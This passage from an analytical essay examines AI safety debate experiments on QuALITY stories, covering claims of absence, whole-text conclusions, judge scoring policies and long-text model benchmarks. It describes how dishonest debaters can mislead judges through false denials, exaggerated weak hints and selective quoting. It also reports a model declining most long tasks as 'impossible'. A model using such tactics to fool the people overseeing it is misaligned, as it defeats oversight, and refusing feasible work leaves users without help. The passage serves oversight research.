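The debate about *Rx* differs from both of these because the marked answer is itself a false claim of absence. The question was what the Red and Green Doctors specialize in. The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and QuALITY marks "Unknown" as correct. But the debater assigned "Blood, Brain" opened by saying that neither answer was right, and quoted a line in which the two services represented "the ancient Earthly arts of medicine and surgery". A second quotation connected the two uniforms to their services. Together,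 the quotations show that the story does reveal the specialties.

One counter-quote should normally be enough to refute "Unknown", but the debaters argued about what the question writer had been thinking, because the judge's task was to pick the marked answer. One debater listed the Red Doctor's work with blood and admitted that the evidence for "Brain" was sparser. The other said there was no proof at all that the Green Doctor handled brains. The judge reasoned that if "Blood, Brain" wasn't correct, "I feel I could just default B", which was "Unknown", and put 60% on it, which the software recorded as a correct verdict.

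Michael and colleagues print this transcript as an example of noise in their data. Everyone who had read the story without a time limit had chosen the marked answer, since the experimenters kept only questions on which those readers agreed. The readers chose from four options, so they may have picked "Unknown" because the other three seemed worse, or they may have missed the line. Answers of this kind are especially error-prone because one overlooked sentence makes them false. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the marked answer was correct. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would agree with the marked answers only about 92.5% of the time.

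### Two rules for the judge

The judge in *Rx* treated "Unknown" as the default answer unless someone proved the alternative. Michael and colleagues describe two policies for such cases. A cautious judge decides only when one side has given positive proof. A bolder judge takes one debater's inability to refute a claim as proof of it, which is closer to how Irving and colleagues expected debate to work between strong players. Michael and colleagues regard the cautious policy as a fallback for the worst case, and expect judges to move toward the bolder one as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled the debaters are.

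Suppose half of a set of questions depend on a true claim of absence and half on a false one, and that opponents are honest enough, or judges careful enough, that a true claim never appears to be refuted. Both the cautious judge and the bolder judge are right whenever the opponent produces a counter-quote. When the opponent produces none, the cautious judge has no proof either way and guesses at random, while the bolder judge accepts the claim. If opponents produce a counter-quote to a false claim with probability d, the cautious judge is right 50% + d/4 of the time and the bolder judge 50% + d/2. When d is 0.9, that is about 73% against 95%.

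So the bolder judge is more accurate at every value of d above 0. But all of its errors are false claims of absence that the opponent failed to refute, and it makes each one confidently. The table shows how the scoring rule penalises this, giving the judge's average score after an opponent's silence, starting from even odds and leaving out the penalty for extra rounds.

| Chance d that the opponent would produce an existing passage | Confidence that silence justifies | Score if the judge reports that confidence | Score if the judge stays at 50% | Score if the judge reports 99% |
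|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −3.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −0.92 | −1.00 | −2.22 |
| 0.7 | 77% | −0.78 | −1.00 | −1.54 |
| 0.9 | 91% | −0.44 | −1.00 | −0.62 |
| 0.99 | 99% | −0.08 | −1.00 | −0.08 |

For a judge who jumps to 99% confidence to do better than one who doesn't update at all, d must be above about 0.83. Below that, the judge loses more from occasional confident mistakes than they gain from all the correct verdicts. Reporting the justified confidence is never worse than either extreme, but it requires the judge to estimate d, which depends on the debaters' skill and on the claim. A judge can make a rough guess after watching the same people debate for months, but has less evidence when facing a new AI system.

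The judges in the human debates seem to have given silence some weight. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters quoted less than consultants. A claim that an opponent cannot refute becomes more credible even without a quotation, while a consultant needs evidence for every claim. Judges who were less than 90% confident tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies, as we would expect if they gave too little weight to an opponent's silence and too much to the silence of a consultant whom nobody could contradict. Other explanations are possible, and judges who were more than 90% confident were overconfident in both debates and consultancies. Judges who were at least 95% sure in a human debate were right 88% of the time.

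The bolder policy also assumes that debaters can refute false claims in the time available. According to Michael and colleagues, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in earlier experiments with physics questions that a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. In these debates, both debaters knew the argument was wrong but neither could confidently say where, so an opponent's silence about a particular step did not show that the step was correct. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in debates about stories. A single claim of absence should be less vulnerable to it, since one passage can refute the claim, but a claim that a story never *implies* something can lead to a long dispute over what counts as implying it.

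Harsh penalties for exposed falsehoods may also discourage honest debaters from making true claims of absence if judges punish honest mistakes and lies equally. Irving and colleagues proposed that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In a debate about *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater wrongly placed some emeralds on Jupiter, the opponent quoted a passage putting them on Mars, and the judge cited this "flat-out lie" when voting for the wrong answer. An honest debater takes a similar risk with every claim of absence, since overlooking one sentence can make a sincere denial false. A dishonest debater who knowingly makes a false denial has less to lose.

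### Whether language models notice omissions

If AI systems take over as debaters and judges, the value of a text's silence as evidence will depend partly on how well they notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in its simplest form. It gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub, and a short conventional program could solve all of them.

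The scores combine the share of deleted items that a model found with the share of its listed items that were really deleted, so copying out the whole original does not earn a high mark. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, at 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0% and the smaller Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 96.0% on the number sequences, but no model exceeded 40.0% on the code.

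Models were much better at finding added lines. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code at the same rate as the deletions and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Extended reasoning raised scores on the deletion task by only 7.9% on average and added about 8,000 tokens per task. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for debate, where the important omission may be a single fact.

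Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate each part of an input to the others. A model has nothing to attend to where a line has been deleted. To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion. Scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also make the task easier by showing where to look.

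A debater who wants to refute a false claim of absence has to find a passage that is in the story. This is much more like finding the inserted lines, which the models did well. The debater also learns what to look for from the claim, as the models did from the marker. On this evidence, refuting "the story never says why Harrow left the navy" should be easier for a model than reading the story and noticing unprompted that the reason is missing. Judges may have more trouble, because they have to notice when an opponent has left a claim unanswered or when a consultant's quotations skip something important. A judge who does not have the text cannot compare versions as the models in the benchmark could.

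The tested models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The test also covers only literal deletions, so a high score would not show that a model can tell when an argument lacks a step or a summary lacks a qualification. Fu and colleagues say that solving the benchmark would not be enough evidence of this broader ability.

Later work has moved toward omissions of meaning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines language models that check clinical notes, where a missing fact can matter as much as a false one. In one case, a single model acting as judge approved all three versions of a note. A system that checked the note fact by fact found that even the supposedly complete version was missing a fact, and a physician who reviewed it blind agreed. The paper also cites an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions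 about as often as objective errors, and concludes that the difficulty appears to be specific to machine judges. If that is right, results from debates with human judges may overstate how well AI judges would handle claims of absence. Checking facts one at a time resembles the role of a debate opponent, who names a particular fact and asks where it is.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to detect omissions without relying on a model to identify them. They changed one fact in a source document, such as a number or a decision, and kept an existing summary of it fixed. Then they measured how much the change lowered the probability a language model assigned to the summary. The probability should drop a lot if the summary mentions the fact and only a little if it omits the fact. They tested four models on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair,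 one summary covered the fact and the other left it out.

The method was poor at distinguishing a change in meaning from a change in wording. After Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for paraphrases that kept the same meaning, it ranked the two kinds of summary correctly only 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A debater searching a story for a reason that the author never states outright faces the same problem.

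## Conclusions that depend on the whole text

One passage can refute a claim of absence, but many whole-text conclusions have no single passage that would prove or refute them. The debaters may privately agree on what the story as a whole means but have no short way to show it to the judge. Michael and colleagues wanted questions of roughly this kind. Their instructions to GPT-4 debaters described the questions as hard to answer from a small quote but easy for anyone who understood the full story.

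A debater can quote more or less of the argument depending on what supports the answer. The examples below use the imaginary story of the *Orsola*.

| The answer rests on | Example | What the honest debater can quote | What the quotations leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count or a superlative | Harrow lies more often than Varga | Each of Harrow's lies | Whether Varga has more lies than the judge has seen |
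| The order of events | Harrow locked the drawer before the charts went missing | Both events | Whether the story tells them in the order they happened |
| A theme, a title or an implied meaning | The title refers to Harrow's marriage | Lines that fit this reading | Whether another reading fits better |
| Many weak hints | Harrow suspects Varga | Each hint, if there is room | How much the hints add up to |

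### Counts and superlatives

Counts suit debate better than the other three kinds because they break down into claims that one debater can support with quotes and the other can refute. Suppose the debaters defend different numbers of deaths in the story. The one with the higher number has to quote the passages where the deaths happen. If the higher number is correct, the honest debater can quote enough deaths to rule out the lower one. If the lower number is correct, the dishonest debater runs out of deaths to quote. The remaining disputes are about what counts, such as whether a crewman who drifts off into space has died.

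Comparisons require more quoted text. Suppose Harrow lies nine times and Varga five times, and each lie takes 80 characters to quote. With 250 characters a turn, each debater can quote up to three lies per turn. The totals are three each after one turn, six to five after two, and nine to five after three. A judge who stops after one turn has no reason to prefer either answer, and one who stops after two cannot be sure that the dishonest debater has no sixth lie left to quote.

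Some questions seem to cover the whole story but need only a quotation or two. One debate about *The Five Hells of Orion* asked what feeling two characters both had at least once. The honest debater argued for "alarm" and quoted one moment for each character. Neither quotation named the feeling; one character was "frozen" and the other's face went white. After one round, the judge was 99% confident in "alarm" over excitement, which was correct. The judge relied less on the quotations than on the common-sense view that a prisoner was unlikely to feel excited.

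Superlative questions can also require judging which of several things matters most, which is harder than counting. In a consultancy about the story *Muck Man*, the judge had to identify the primary benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person surgically adapted to another planet. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The consultant defended the other answer, superhuman powers, admitting that convicts got shorter sentences but calling this a secondary benefit. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose to 75%.

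The judge then used the position numbers that the software attaches to each quote to find gaps between the quotes, and asked the consultant for the missing text. It showed that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling and that high pay attracted few people, which was why the law offered convicts the deal. After nine speeches the judge was 90% sure of the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe this success as unusual for a consultancy.

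### The order of events

To show that one event came before another, an honest debater has to quote both and establish which happened first. The software helps with part of this by listing all the quotes from a debate in the order they appear in the story, so the judge can see which passage comes earlier without trusting either debater.

This helped decide the debate about *The Cool War*, in which the Soviet spy Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The honest debater, arguing that Pashkov wanted scapegoats, opened with a report that two arrested Cuban agents blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This is strong evidence because Pashkov seems to state his own motive. The judge overlooked the mention of arms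 in the honest debater's quotation, and its confidence in the correct answer fell to 30%.

A second round brought the judge back to 60%. The honest debater then pointed out that Pashkov's remark came before the events in its own quotations. In the software's numbering, the remark is at position 2,021, Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car at 3,711, and a captain reports finding it at 5,913. Meanwhile the dishonest debater, trying to supply a long passage the judge had requested, quoted the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice just before the sale. The judge noted that all the honest debater's evidence came later and that the opponent had not contested it, and went to 99%.

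The order mattered because it changed the meaning of the earlier quotation. If Pashkov goes on to frame the Cubans, his friendly remark looks like something he said to win their trust. But the order alone does not prove this, since he could have sold the arms in good faith and decided to frame them only later. The honest debater could have made a stronger case by quoting an instruction to keep the Cubans in town, given between the sale and the planting of the invoice. GPT-4 found this instruction when acting as a consultant on the same question, but the human debater did not use it.

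When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, they showed the judge both Pashkov's remark and the captain's report about the invoice. Neither copy argued from the order of events. They repeated the same quotations for seven rounds, until the judge called the debate "circular" and stopped with 65% confidence in the correct answer. The human debaters had additional evidence, so the two debates are not directly comparable, but in both the judge needed someone to explain how the passages fitted together.

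The order in which a story tells events can also mislead. *The Avenger* opens with its narrator, Robert, having just killed Peter, one of the scientists who created him, and then goes back in time. The question was what readers can understand about this scene by the end. The honest debater argued that Robert is a logical being who nevertheless feels emotion about the killing, and quoted a line from the scene in which a tear runs down his cheek. The judge complained that this relied on "early information" and stopped after one round, 70% sure of the wrong answer. But the opening scene happens last in time, as the dishonest debater had explained in the same round. The rule that later passages outweigh earlier ones, which had worked for *The Cool War*, favored the wrong answer here.

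### Themes, titles and implied meanings

To defend an interpretation, an honest debater has to show that parts of the story fit it and that those parts fit the opposing interpretation less well. Quotations can support the first claim, but the second compares two accounts of the whole story, which the judge has not read.

One debate asked about the significance of the title *Jupiter's Joke*. The story's hero, Casey Ritter, avoids a prison sentence by agreeing to visit the scorpion-like people who live in Jupiter's Great Red Spot. According to the correct answer, the joke is that these creatures are less deadly than people think, so the deal may be a good one. The wrong answer was that the scorpions are tricking Casey and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom.

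The honest debater needed to establish that Casey expected the scorpions to be deadly, that they were not, and that the title refers to this contrast. Quotations could prove or support the first two claims but not the third. The honest debater quoted a line that describes the scorpions as not ferocious if left alone. The dishonest debater replied with quotations about their queen's violent temper, and admitted it had no direct evidence of a ransom plan because the debaters' text was cut off before the ending. The judge had leaned 65% towards the wrong answer, but returned to 50% and asked both sides to connect their arguments to the idea of a joke.

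Neither debater could support a reading of the title with a quotation. The dishonest debater suggested that the scorpions were luring Casey to their palace under the pretence of a deal. The honest debater conceded that the story did not really discuss a joke, and described the title as literary irony. The judge then voted 90% for the wrong answer, partly because it seemed the more reasonable account of the story, and partly because the honest debater had made a mistake about where the emeralds had been. Their location had nothing to do with the meaning of the title, but the judge could check it. When no quotation bears directly on the question, a debater's accuracy on side issues can determine the judge's vote.

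Beth Barnes described a related problem in a comment on Bowman's *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), which reports one of the earlier experiments with QuALITY, in which debate did not help judges who had skimmed the text. Barnes had previously run debates about a short story and concluded that she did not expect debate to work robustly on such questions. Her main reason was that people often do not know why they think a text implies something. Their view combines prior expectations about what the text might be saying with reactions to its style and choice of words, and they cannot always tell which words caused the reaction.

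A reader may sense that the narrator of the *Orsola* story dislikes Varga. Asked for evidence, the reader quotes "Varga smiled, as she always did," and the opponent replies that this is just a smile. The reply may be fair, but it hardly addresses the real basis for the impression, which may be fifty small choices of adjective that the reader never consciously noticed. An honest debater in this position ends up defending a reason that was not the real one. Prior expectations are no easier to defend, because nothing in the text supports them. But the judge might share them, or might react to a quoted passage as the debater did, without needing an explanation. This gives the honest debater some hope, at least where the tone of a short passage is typical of the whole.

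Barnes's comment links to debates about one story and gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence of how such debates can fail than of how often they do. She also guessed that Bowman's experiment had failed for a different reason, that the debates were too shallow. Paul Christiano replied that QuALITY seemed to produce crisper failures than her story had, and that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle it. Michael and colleagues later reported 84% accuracy for human debates, which supports him, although that figure covers all question types together.

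### Many weak hints

Barnes described another difficulty, which arises when the evidence is many quotations that each prove only a little. The honest debater then needs a decent estimate of how much each quotation is worth to claim that, say, ten quotations weakly support the answer and that their evidence is additive rather than redundant. It is additive if each quotation gives the judge a new reason to accept the answer, and redundant if they all repeat the same reason.

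The outcome of a debate can depend heavily on how much the debaters can quote. Suppose the honest debater has ten passages, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in a story where the correct answer is true as in one where the wrong answer is true. Together, they multiply the odds of the correct answer by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. The dishonest debater has three passages that each double the odds of the wrong answer, multiplying them by 2³, or 8, in total. A judge who starts at even odds and sees all thirteen passages should reach odds of 13.8 to 8 for the correct answer, a probability of 63%.

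If each side may show only five passages, the honest debater's total falls to 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, while the dishonest debater can still show all three strong passages. The odds for the correct answer are then 3.7 to 8, a probability of 32%.

| Passages allowed per side | Honest debater's total | Dishonest debater's total | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 39% |
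| 3 | 2.2 | 8 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 8 | 32% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 8 | 63% |

At first, allowing more quotation makes the judge's position worse. The probability falls until the dishonest debater has used all three passages, and returns to 50% only when each side may show eight passages. If each passage takes 125 characters, a debater can quote two per turn, so quoting five passages takes three turns and quoting ten takes five turns. The average human debate was long enough for about five passages.

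The scoring rule gives the judge little reason to wait for the rest. A judge who reports 63%, and is right to be that confident, can expect a score of about −0.95, only 0.05 better than a coin flip. Reaching a fifth round takes four decisions to continue, which together lower the score by 0.20. A judge who knew this in advance would score better by stopping immediately and reporting 50%.

A quote limit favours the side whose evidence is in a few strong passages, and that can just as well be the honest side. But the people who chose the correct answers had read the whole text. When a few striking passages point one way and the total evidence points the other, the answer marked correct will probably match the total evidence, and the limit then hurts the honest debater. The experimenters also paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, which may well be tempting because one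 or two passages seem to support it.

The example assumes that the passages are independent, but they may partly repeat each other. If each one after the first has only half its original effect (it multiplies the odds by the square root of 1.3), the honest debater's ten passages together multiply the odds by 1.3⁵·⁵, or about 4.2. The probability of the correct answer is then 35%, even when the judge sees all ten. Redundancy can therefore matter as much as whether the judge sees the evidence.

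Debaters can use quotations to argue about how much several hints are worth together. For example, the locked chart drawer is one of several hints that Harrow suspects Varga. If the opponent can explain all of them by saying that Harrow is a worrier, they amount to one weak hint. The honest debater could reply with a passage in which Harrow leaves the medicine cabinet open all night, which a worrier would be unlikely to do. If the opponent then needs a separate explanation for each hint, the hints are worth more together.

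The example also assumes that the judge weighs each passage correctly, and small errors multiply over ten passages. A judge who values each passage at 1.2 instead of 1.3 ends at 44% for the correct answer, and one who values each at 1.4 ends at 78%. Few people could confidently say whether a hint like the locked drawer should count as 1.2, 1.3 or 1.4. A judge who ignores weak hints altogether counts no evidence for the honest side and ends at 11%.

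Some language models have rejected a well-supported conclusion because the text never stated it outright. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked models to check claims about recent novels. One true claim described a ghost called Clover as benevolent. Clover plays music to cheer the heroine up, keeps her company and tries to protect her from an evil spirit, but the book never directly calls Clover kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged that Clover seemed helpful, but rejected the claim because the text did not explicitly state that she was entirely benevolent. A debate judge that reasoned this way would reject any conclusion that rests on hints.

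Debaters also choose which passages to show. A typical story has hundreds of sentences, and a motivated reader could probably find ten that slightly favour almost any answer. A judge should therefore give a debater's hint less weight than the same hint would deserve if found by chance. A real dishonest debater would also go beyond three passages and fill the remaining space with weak hints for the wrong answer. The judge sees only the chosen passages and has to estimate from them which side had better material to choose from.

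### Splitting a conclusion into claims that debaters can quote

A defender of debate can reply that the honest side does not have to show all of its evidence. It can state the conclusion, list the smaller claims that support it, and quote evidence only for the claim that the opponent disputes. Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate, which follows a single line of objection and reply.

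Some whole-text conclusions can be broken into a few separate facts. Another claim in the collection by Karpinska and colleagues is that, in Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, a woman named Emily was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared in 1966. The scenes set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. But the reader learns that Emily's baby, Laura, was adopted and later had a daughter, Annie, and near the end John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole book and still rejected the claim, because the book never explicitly names the father. An honest debater could list these facts in a few lines. The dishonest debater would have to deny one of them, and the honest debater could answer with a quotation.

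The same method can shorten an argument that rests on many hints. The honest debater briefly describes ten passages that support the conclusion and claims that no single alternative explanation accounts for them all. The dishonest debater attacks the weakest passage, and both debaters quote only the text relevant to it. If the judge can trust the dishonest debater to have picked the weakest passage, and that passage survives the attack, the judge has evidence for the other nine.

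It fails when the debaters disagree about how much the hints are worth. The opponent can accept that all ten passages exist and say that each multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Together they would then multiply the odds by 2.6 instead of 13.8, leaving the correct answer at 24%. Neither debater has a quotation that proves 1.3 or 1.1. A dishonest debater can exploit this by slightly exaggerating ten hints. The honest debater can show that any one of them is a little weaker than claimed, but this makes the opponent seem only a little careless, even though the combined exaggeration may decide the case. This is a milder version of the problem Barnes and Christiano found in the physics debates.

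To split a conclusion into smaller claims, a debater must also know what those claims are. Readers who cannot tell which words created an impression, like the readers Barnes described, have nothing to list. Some conclusions also require a final inference that no list of smaller claims provides. In the debate about *Jupiter's Joke*, even a perfect list of facts about the scorpions would not have shown what the title meant.

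Michael and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry. Their debaters settled questions with a small set of claims, each backed by the text. This may not work for knowledge that comes from very complex patterns or a great many examples, such as expert intuition, knowledge of a language, and practical know-how. A native speaker, for instance, may be certain that a sentence sounds rude but unable to justify this except by pointing to a lifetime of conversations. Future AI systems may have a lot of such knowledge. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to test debate on questions about it, or find another way to extract it.

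They also hope that if both debaters' best arguments are too complex for the judge, the judge will at least remain uncertain rather than become confident in the wrong answer. Bowman expressed a similar hope in reply to Barnes. He accepted that debate fails on some non-trivial questions, but wanted to know whether each failure is at least a draw. The example of the ten passages suggests that a failure may not be a draw. With five passages per side, a judge who correctly weighs everything shown but forgets what the limit kept out would lean towards the wrong answer by about two to one.

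### Whether language models can draw conclusions from long texts

An AI debater cannot defend a whole-text conclusion that it has failed to reach. Researchers have tested whether models can reach such conclusions by giving them the whole text, with no debate, and asking questions whose answers depend on much of it.

Karpinska and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, NoCha, on 67 books, nearly all of them novels from 2023 and 2024. Readers of the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. A model got credit only if it labeled both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, and no open-weight model beat chance. Human readers who checked a sample of single claims agreed with 97.4% of the labels. GPT-4o labeled about 77% of single claims correctly, so the gap between it and the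 human readers is large but smaller than its pair score suggests.

For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed to check each one. Almost half needed the whole book. The six commercial models averaged 41.6% on those pairs, 47.6% on pairs that needed a longer passage, and 59.8% on pairs that needed only one or two sentences.

Karpinska and colleagues also replaced the whole book with excerpts picked by a keyword search, which puts a model in roughly the position of a debate judge. With 50 excerpts, averaging 17% of a book, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs and 41.4% of the whole-book pairs. With five excerpts, it got 25.9% of the whole-book pairs, about the same as guessing. There were only 15 sentence-level pairs, so the scores on them are rough. A debate judge also gets arguments, and debaters choose excerpts more intelligently than a keyword search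 does. Still, this is some evidence that excerpts lose more of their value when a claim depends on the whole text.

The models often gave wrong reasons for correct labels. Among the correct labels that the researchers checked, the share with a faulty explanation ranged from 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus to 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, a model correctly pointed to early hints about how a murder victim would die, then denied that any existed when it checked the opposite claim. A debater that gave explanations like these could lose while defending the correct answer.

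Newer models still had trouble with counting. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long collections of short texts and on transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions were about totals, comparisons and changes over time, such as how many spells the characters cast. Fans of the show had already counted these by hand. When the input reached about 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%, even with partial credit for near misses.

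In the collections of short texts, a model had to categorize each item and then count the items in each category, and most of the difficulty lay in keeping count. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category for every item, the scores of the four models they tested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. On the transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a search tool and up to five steps to use it than when it read them in full. A debater who looks for useful quotations without reading the whole story may make similar mistakes.

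Newer models did not always score higher. On collections of about 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible or intractable, and got 52.8% of those right. These inputs are far longer than the stories in the debate experiments, so the results apply more to debates over large collections of documents than to debates over a short story.

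Models seem better at drawing conclusions from scattered hints. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes a test based on a tabletop detective game, in which models compete with computer science undergraduates from a leading university. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to the level of the top 14%. They had an advantage over people when the evidence was incomplete and the answer required a bold guess from several small hints. They did worse when the evidence was spread over longer texts, even though these texts were well within the models' length limits.

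This advantage could help AI debaters find the right reading of a story, but the judge cannot tell from a correct guess which hints led to it or how strongly each one supported it. The test also leaves little room to measure further progress, since the paper predicts that the strongest models will reach the test's ceiling by the end of 2026.

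## How question difficulty has been defined and measured

To test whether debate can handle claims of absence and whole-text conclusions, a researcher has to know which questions depend on them. QuALITY has no label for claims of absence and gives only a rough rating of how much of a text a question needs. Researchers who ran debates on QuALITY chose hard questions using measures that Pang and colleagues had collected to test how well models understand long texts.

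### Writing and checking the questions

Two writers read each text and wrote ten questions each. Pang and colleagues suggested subjects such as characters' motives, the causes of events, the lesson of the text, and what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions: most careful readers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most people who had only 45 seconds got it wrong.

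Five annotators then answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button that showed the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a word. After that the text disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose. If at least three of the five chose wrongly or ran out of time, the question went into QuALITY-HARD.

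This label depends partly on the annotators' experience, so the same question could be labeled hard in an early round but not in a late one. Annotators got better at searching, and their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. If each of the five annotators had an independent 39.5% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would have a 69% chance of being included in QuALITY-HARD, compared with 35% if each had a 58.4% chance.

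For the untimed check, annotators read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it. Three people answered each question in QuALITY's training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. They also said whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needs to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor. Pang and colleagues used the last two judgments only as feedback to the question writers. After this check, 6,737 of the 7,620 questions remained.

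The context rating had four options. The table shows their wording and how often untimed readers chose them, with the two options for the longest contexts combined. It separates QuALITY-HARD from the remaining questions, which Pang and colleagues call EASY.

| Context rating | HARD | EASY |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a sentence or two of context" | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| "At least a long paragraph or two of context" | 55.2% | 52.2% |
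| "At least a third of the passage for context", or "Most or all of the passage for context" | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Questions that the timed annotators got wrong were thus only slightly more likely to need a large part of the text. The true connection may be stronger, because the ratings are noisy. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The median was 0.71 for the answers, 0.21 for the distractor votes and 0.12 for the context ratings.

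Readers may have disagreed because the rating can mean either the amount of text that contains the answer or the amount one must have read to understand the answer. Harrow's remark "I was afraid, that's all" is one sentence long, but a reader cannot tell what it explains without knowing that he has just turned the ship around.

### Labels for types of question

Pang and colleagues sorted all the questions by question word and found that difficulty did not vary much between the types. They also labeled 500 random questions by hand with the kind of reasoning each required, judging from the questions and answer options without reading the full texts.

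The only negative category, "Not/except", contained 19 of the 500 questions, 13 of them HARD and 6 EASY. If such questions were equally likely to be HARD or EASY, at least 13 of the 19 would be HARD about 8% of the time. The category covers questions that reverse the usual task, such as which word *least* describes a character, but it does not identify answers that depend on something the text never says. For example, the answer "Unknown" in the debate about *Rx* is a claim of absence, but the question is worded positively, asking what the two doctors specialize in.

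A "Not/except" question may not need a claim of absence once the experimenters have cut its four options to two. In the question about the narrator's scepticism towards Gorb, the wrong option would be one of the narrator's real reasons, so the honest debater could rule it out by quoting the passage where the narrator gives that reason. The "Not/except" label would therefore miss some claims of absence and include questions that a quotation can settle.

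### The filters in debate experiments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first debate experiments on QuALITY, in which judges saw one argument for each of two answers and had 90 seconds with the text. The researchers needed a wrong answer that someone could plausibly defend, so they kept a question only if at least three of the five timed annotators had chosen the same wrong option, or if more than half of the untimed readers had voted for the same distractor. They kept an average of 13.3 of the 20 questions about each text.

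In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reused texts and questions from the one-turn experiment, added a reply to each argument, and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. hid the text completely and filtered questions more strictly. Both started from the QuALITY-HARD questions about Project Gutenberg stories and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

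| Experiment | Timed annotators | Untimed readers | Context rating | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Three of five chose the same wrong option (or the distractor condition holds) | More than half chose the same distractor (or the timed condition holds) | Not used | 1,472 on 112 texts |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | As in the one-turn experiment | As in the one-turn experiment | Not used | 10 to 14 per text |
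| Michael and colleagues | Most were wrong | All were right | More than a sentence or two | About 106 in the human debates |
| Khan and colleagues | Most were wrong | All were right and found the question unambiguous | Not in the main description | 400 and 291 for AI judges, 153 and 47 for human judges |

Two of the question totals are calculated from other figures. The one-turn data contains 2,944 arguments, two for each question, which gives 1,472 questions. Michael and colleagues report 154 human debates and an average of 1.45 debates per question, which gives about 106 questions.

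The one-turn filter is stricter than QuALITY-HARD in one way and looser in another. A question enters QuALITY-HARD even if three timed annotators choose three different wrong options, but the one-turn filter requires them to choose the same one. However, a question that every timed annotator answered correctly can still pass the one-turn filter if enough readers voted for the same distractor. The filter therefore selects questions with one tempting wrong answer, whether or not a hurried reader would find them hard.

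The context rating is the only condition that concerns how much of the story an answer rests on. It removes questions that seem to need only a sentence or two, but does not select questions about the story as a whole. Applied to the shares in the earlier table, the filter of Michael and colleagues would drop about a fifth of QuALITY-HARD. Readers thought that a long paragraph or two was enough for about two-thirds of the remaining questions. The filter also let through to a debate at least one question, about Starre's asteroid, that a single sentence decided.

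### Five kinds of difficulty

The filters combine at least five properties that could affect a debate in different ways.

A question is hard to answer by skimming if a person who has the text but little time usually fails to answer it. This kind of difficulty was important in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, whose judges had the text and a time limit. It matters less when the text is hidden from the judge, because the judge cannot skim and the debaters have already read the story. A hurried reader can miss an answer just because the story and the question use different words, such as "the service" for the navy, but an honest debater who knows the sentence can quote it in one turn.

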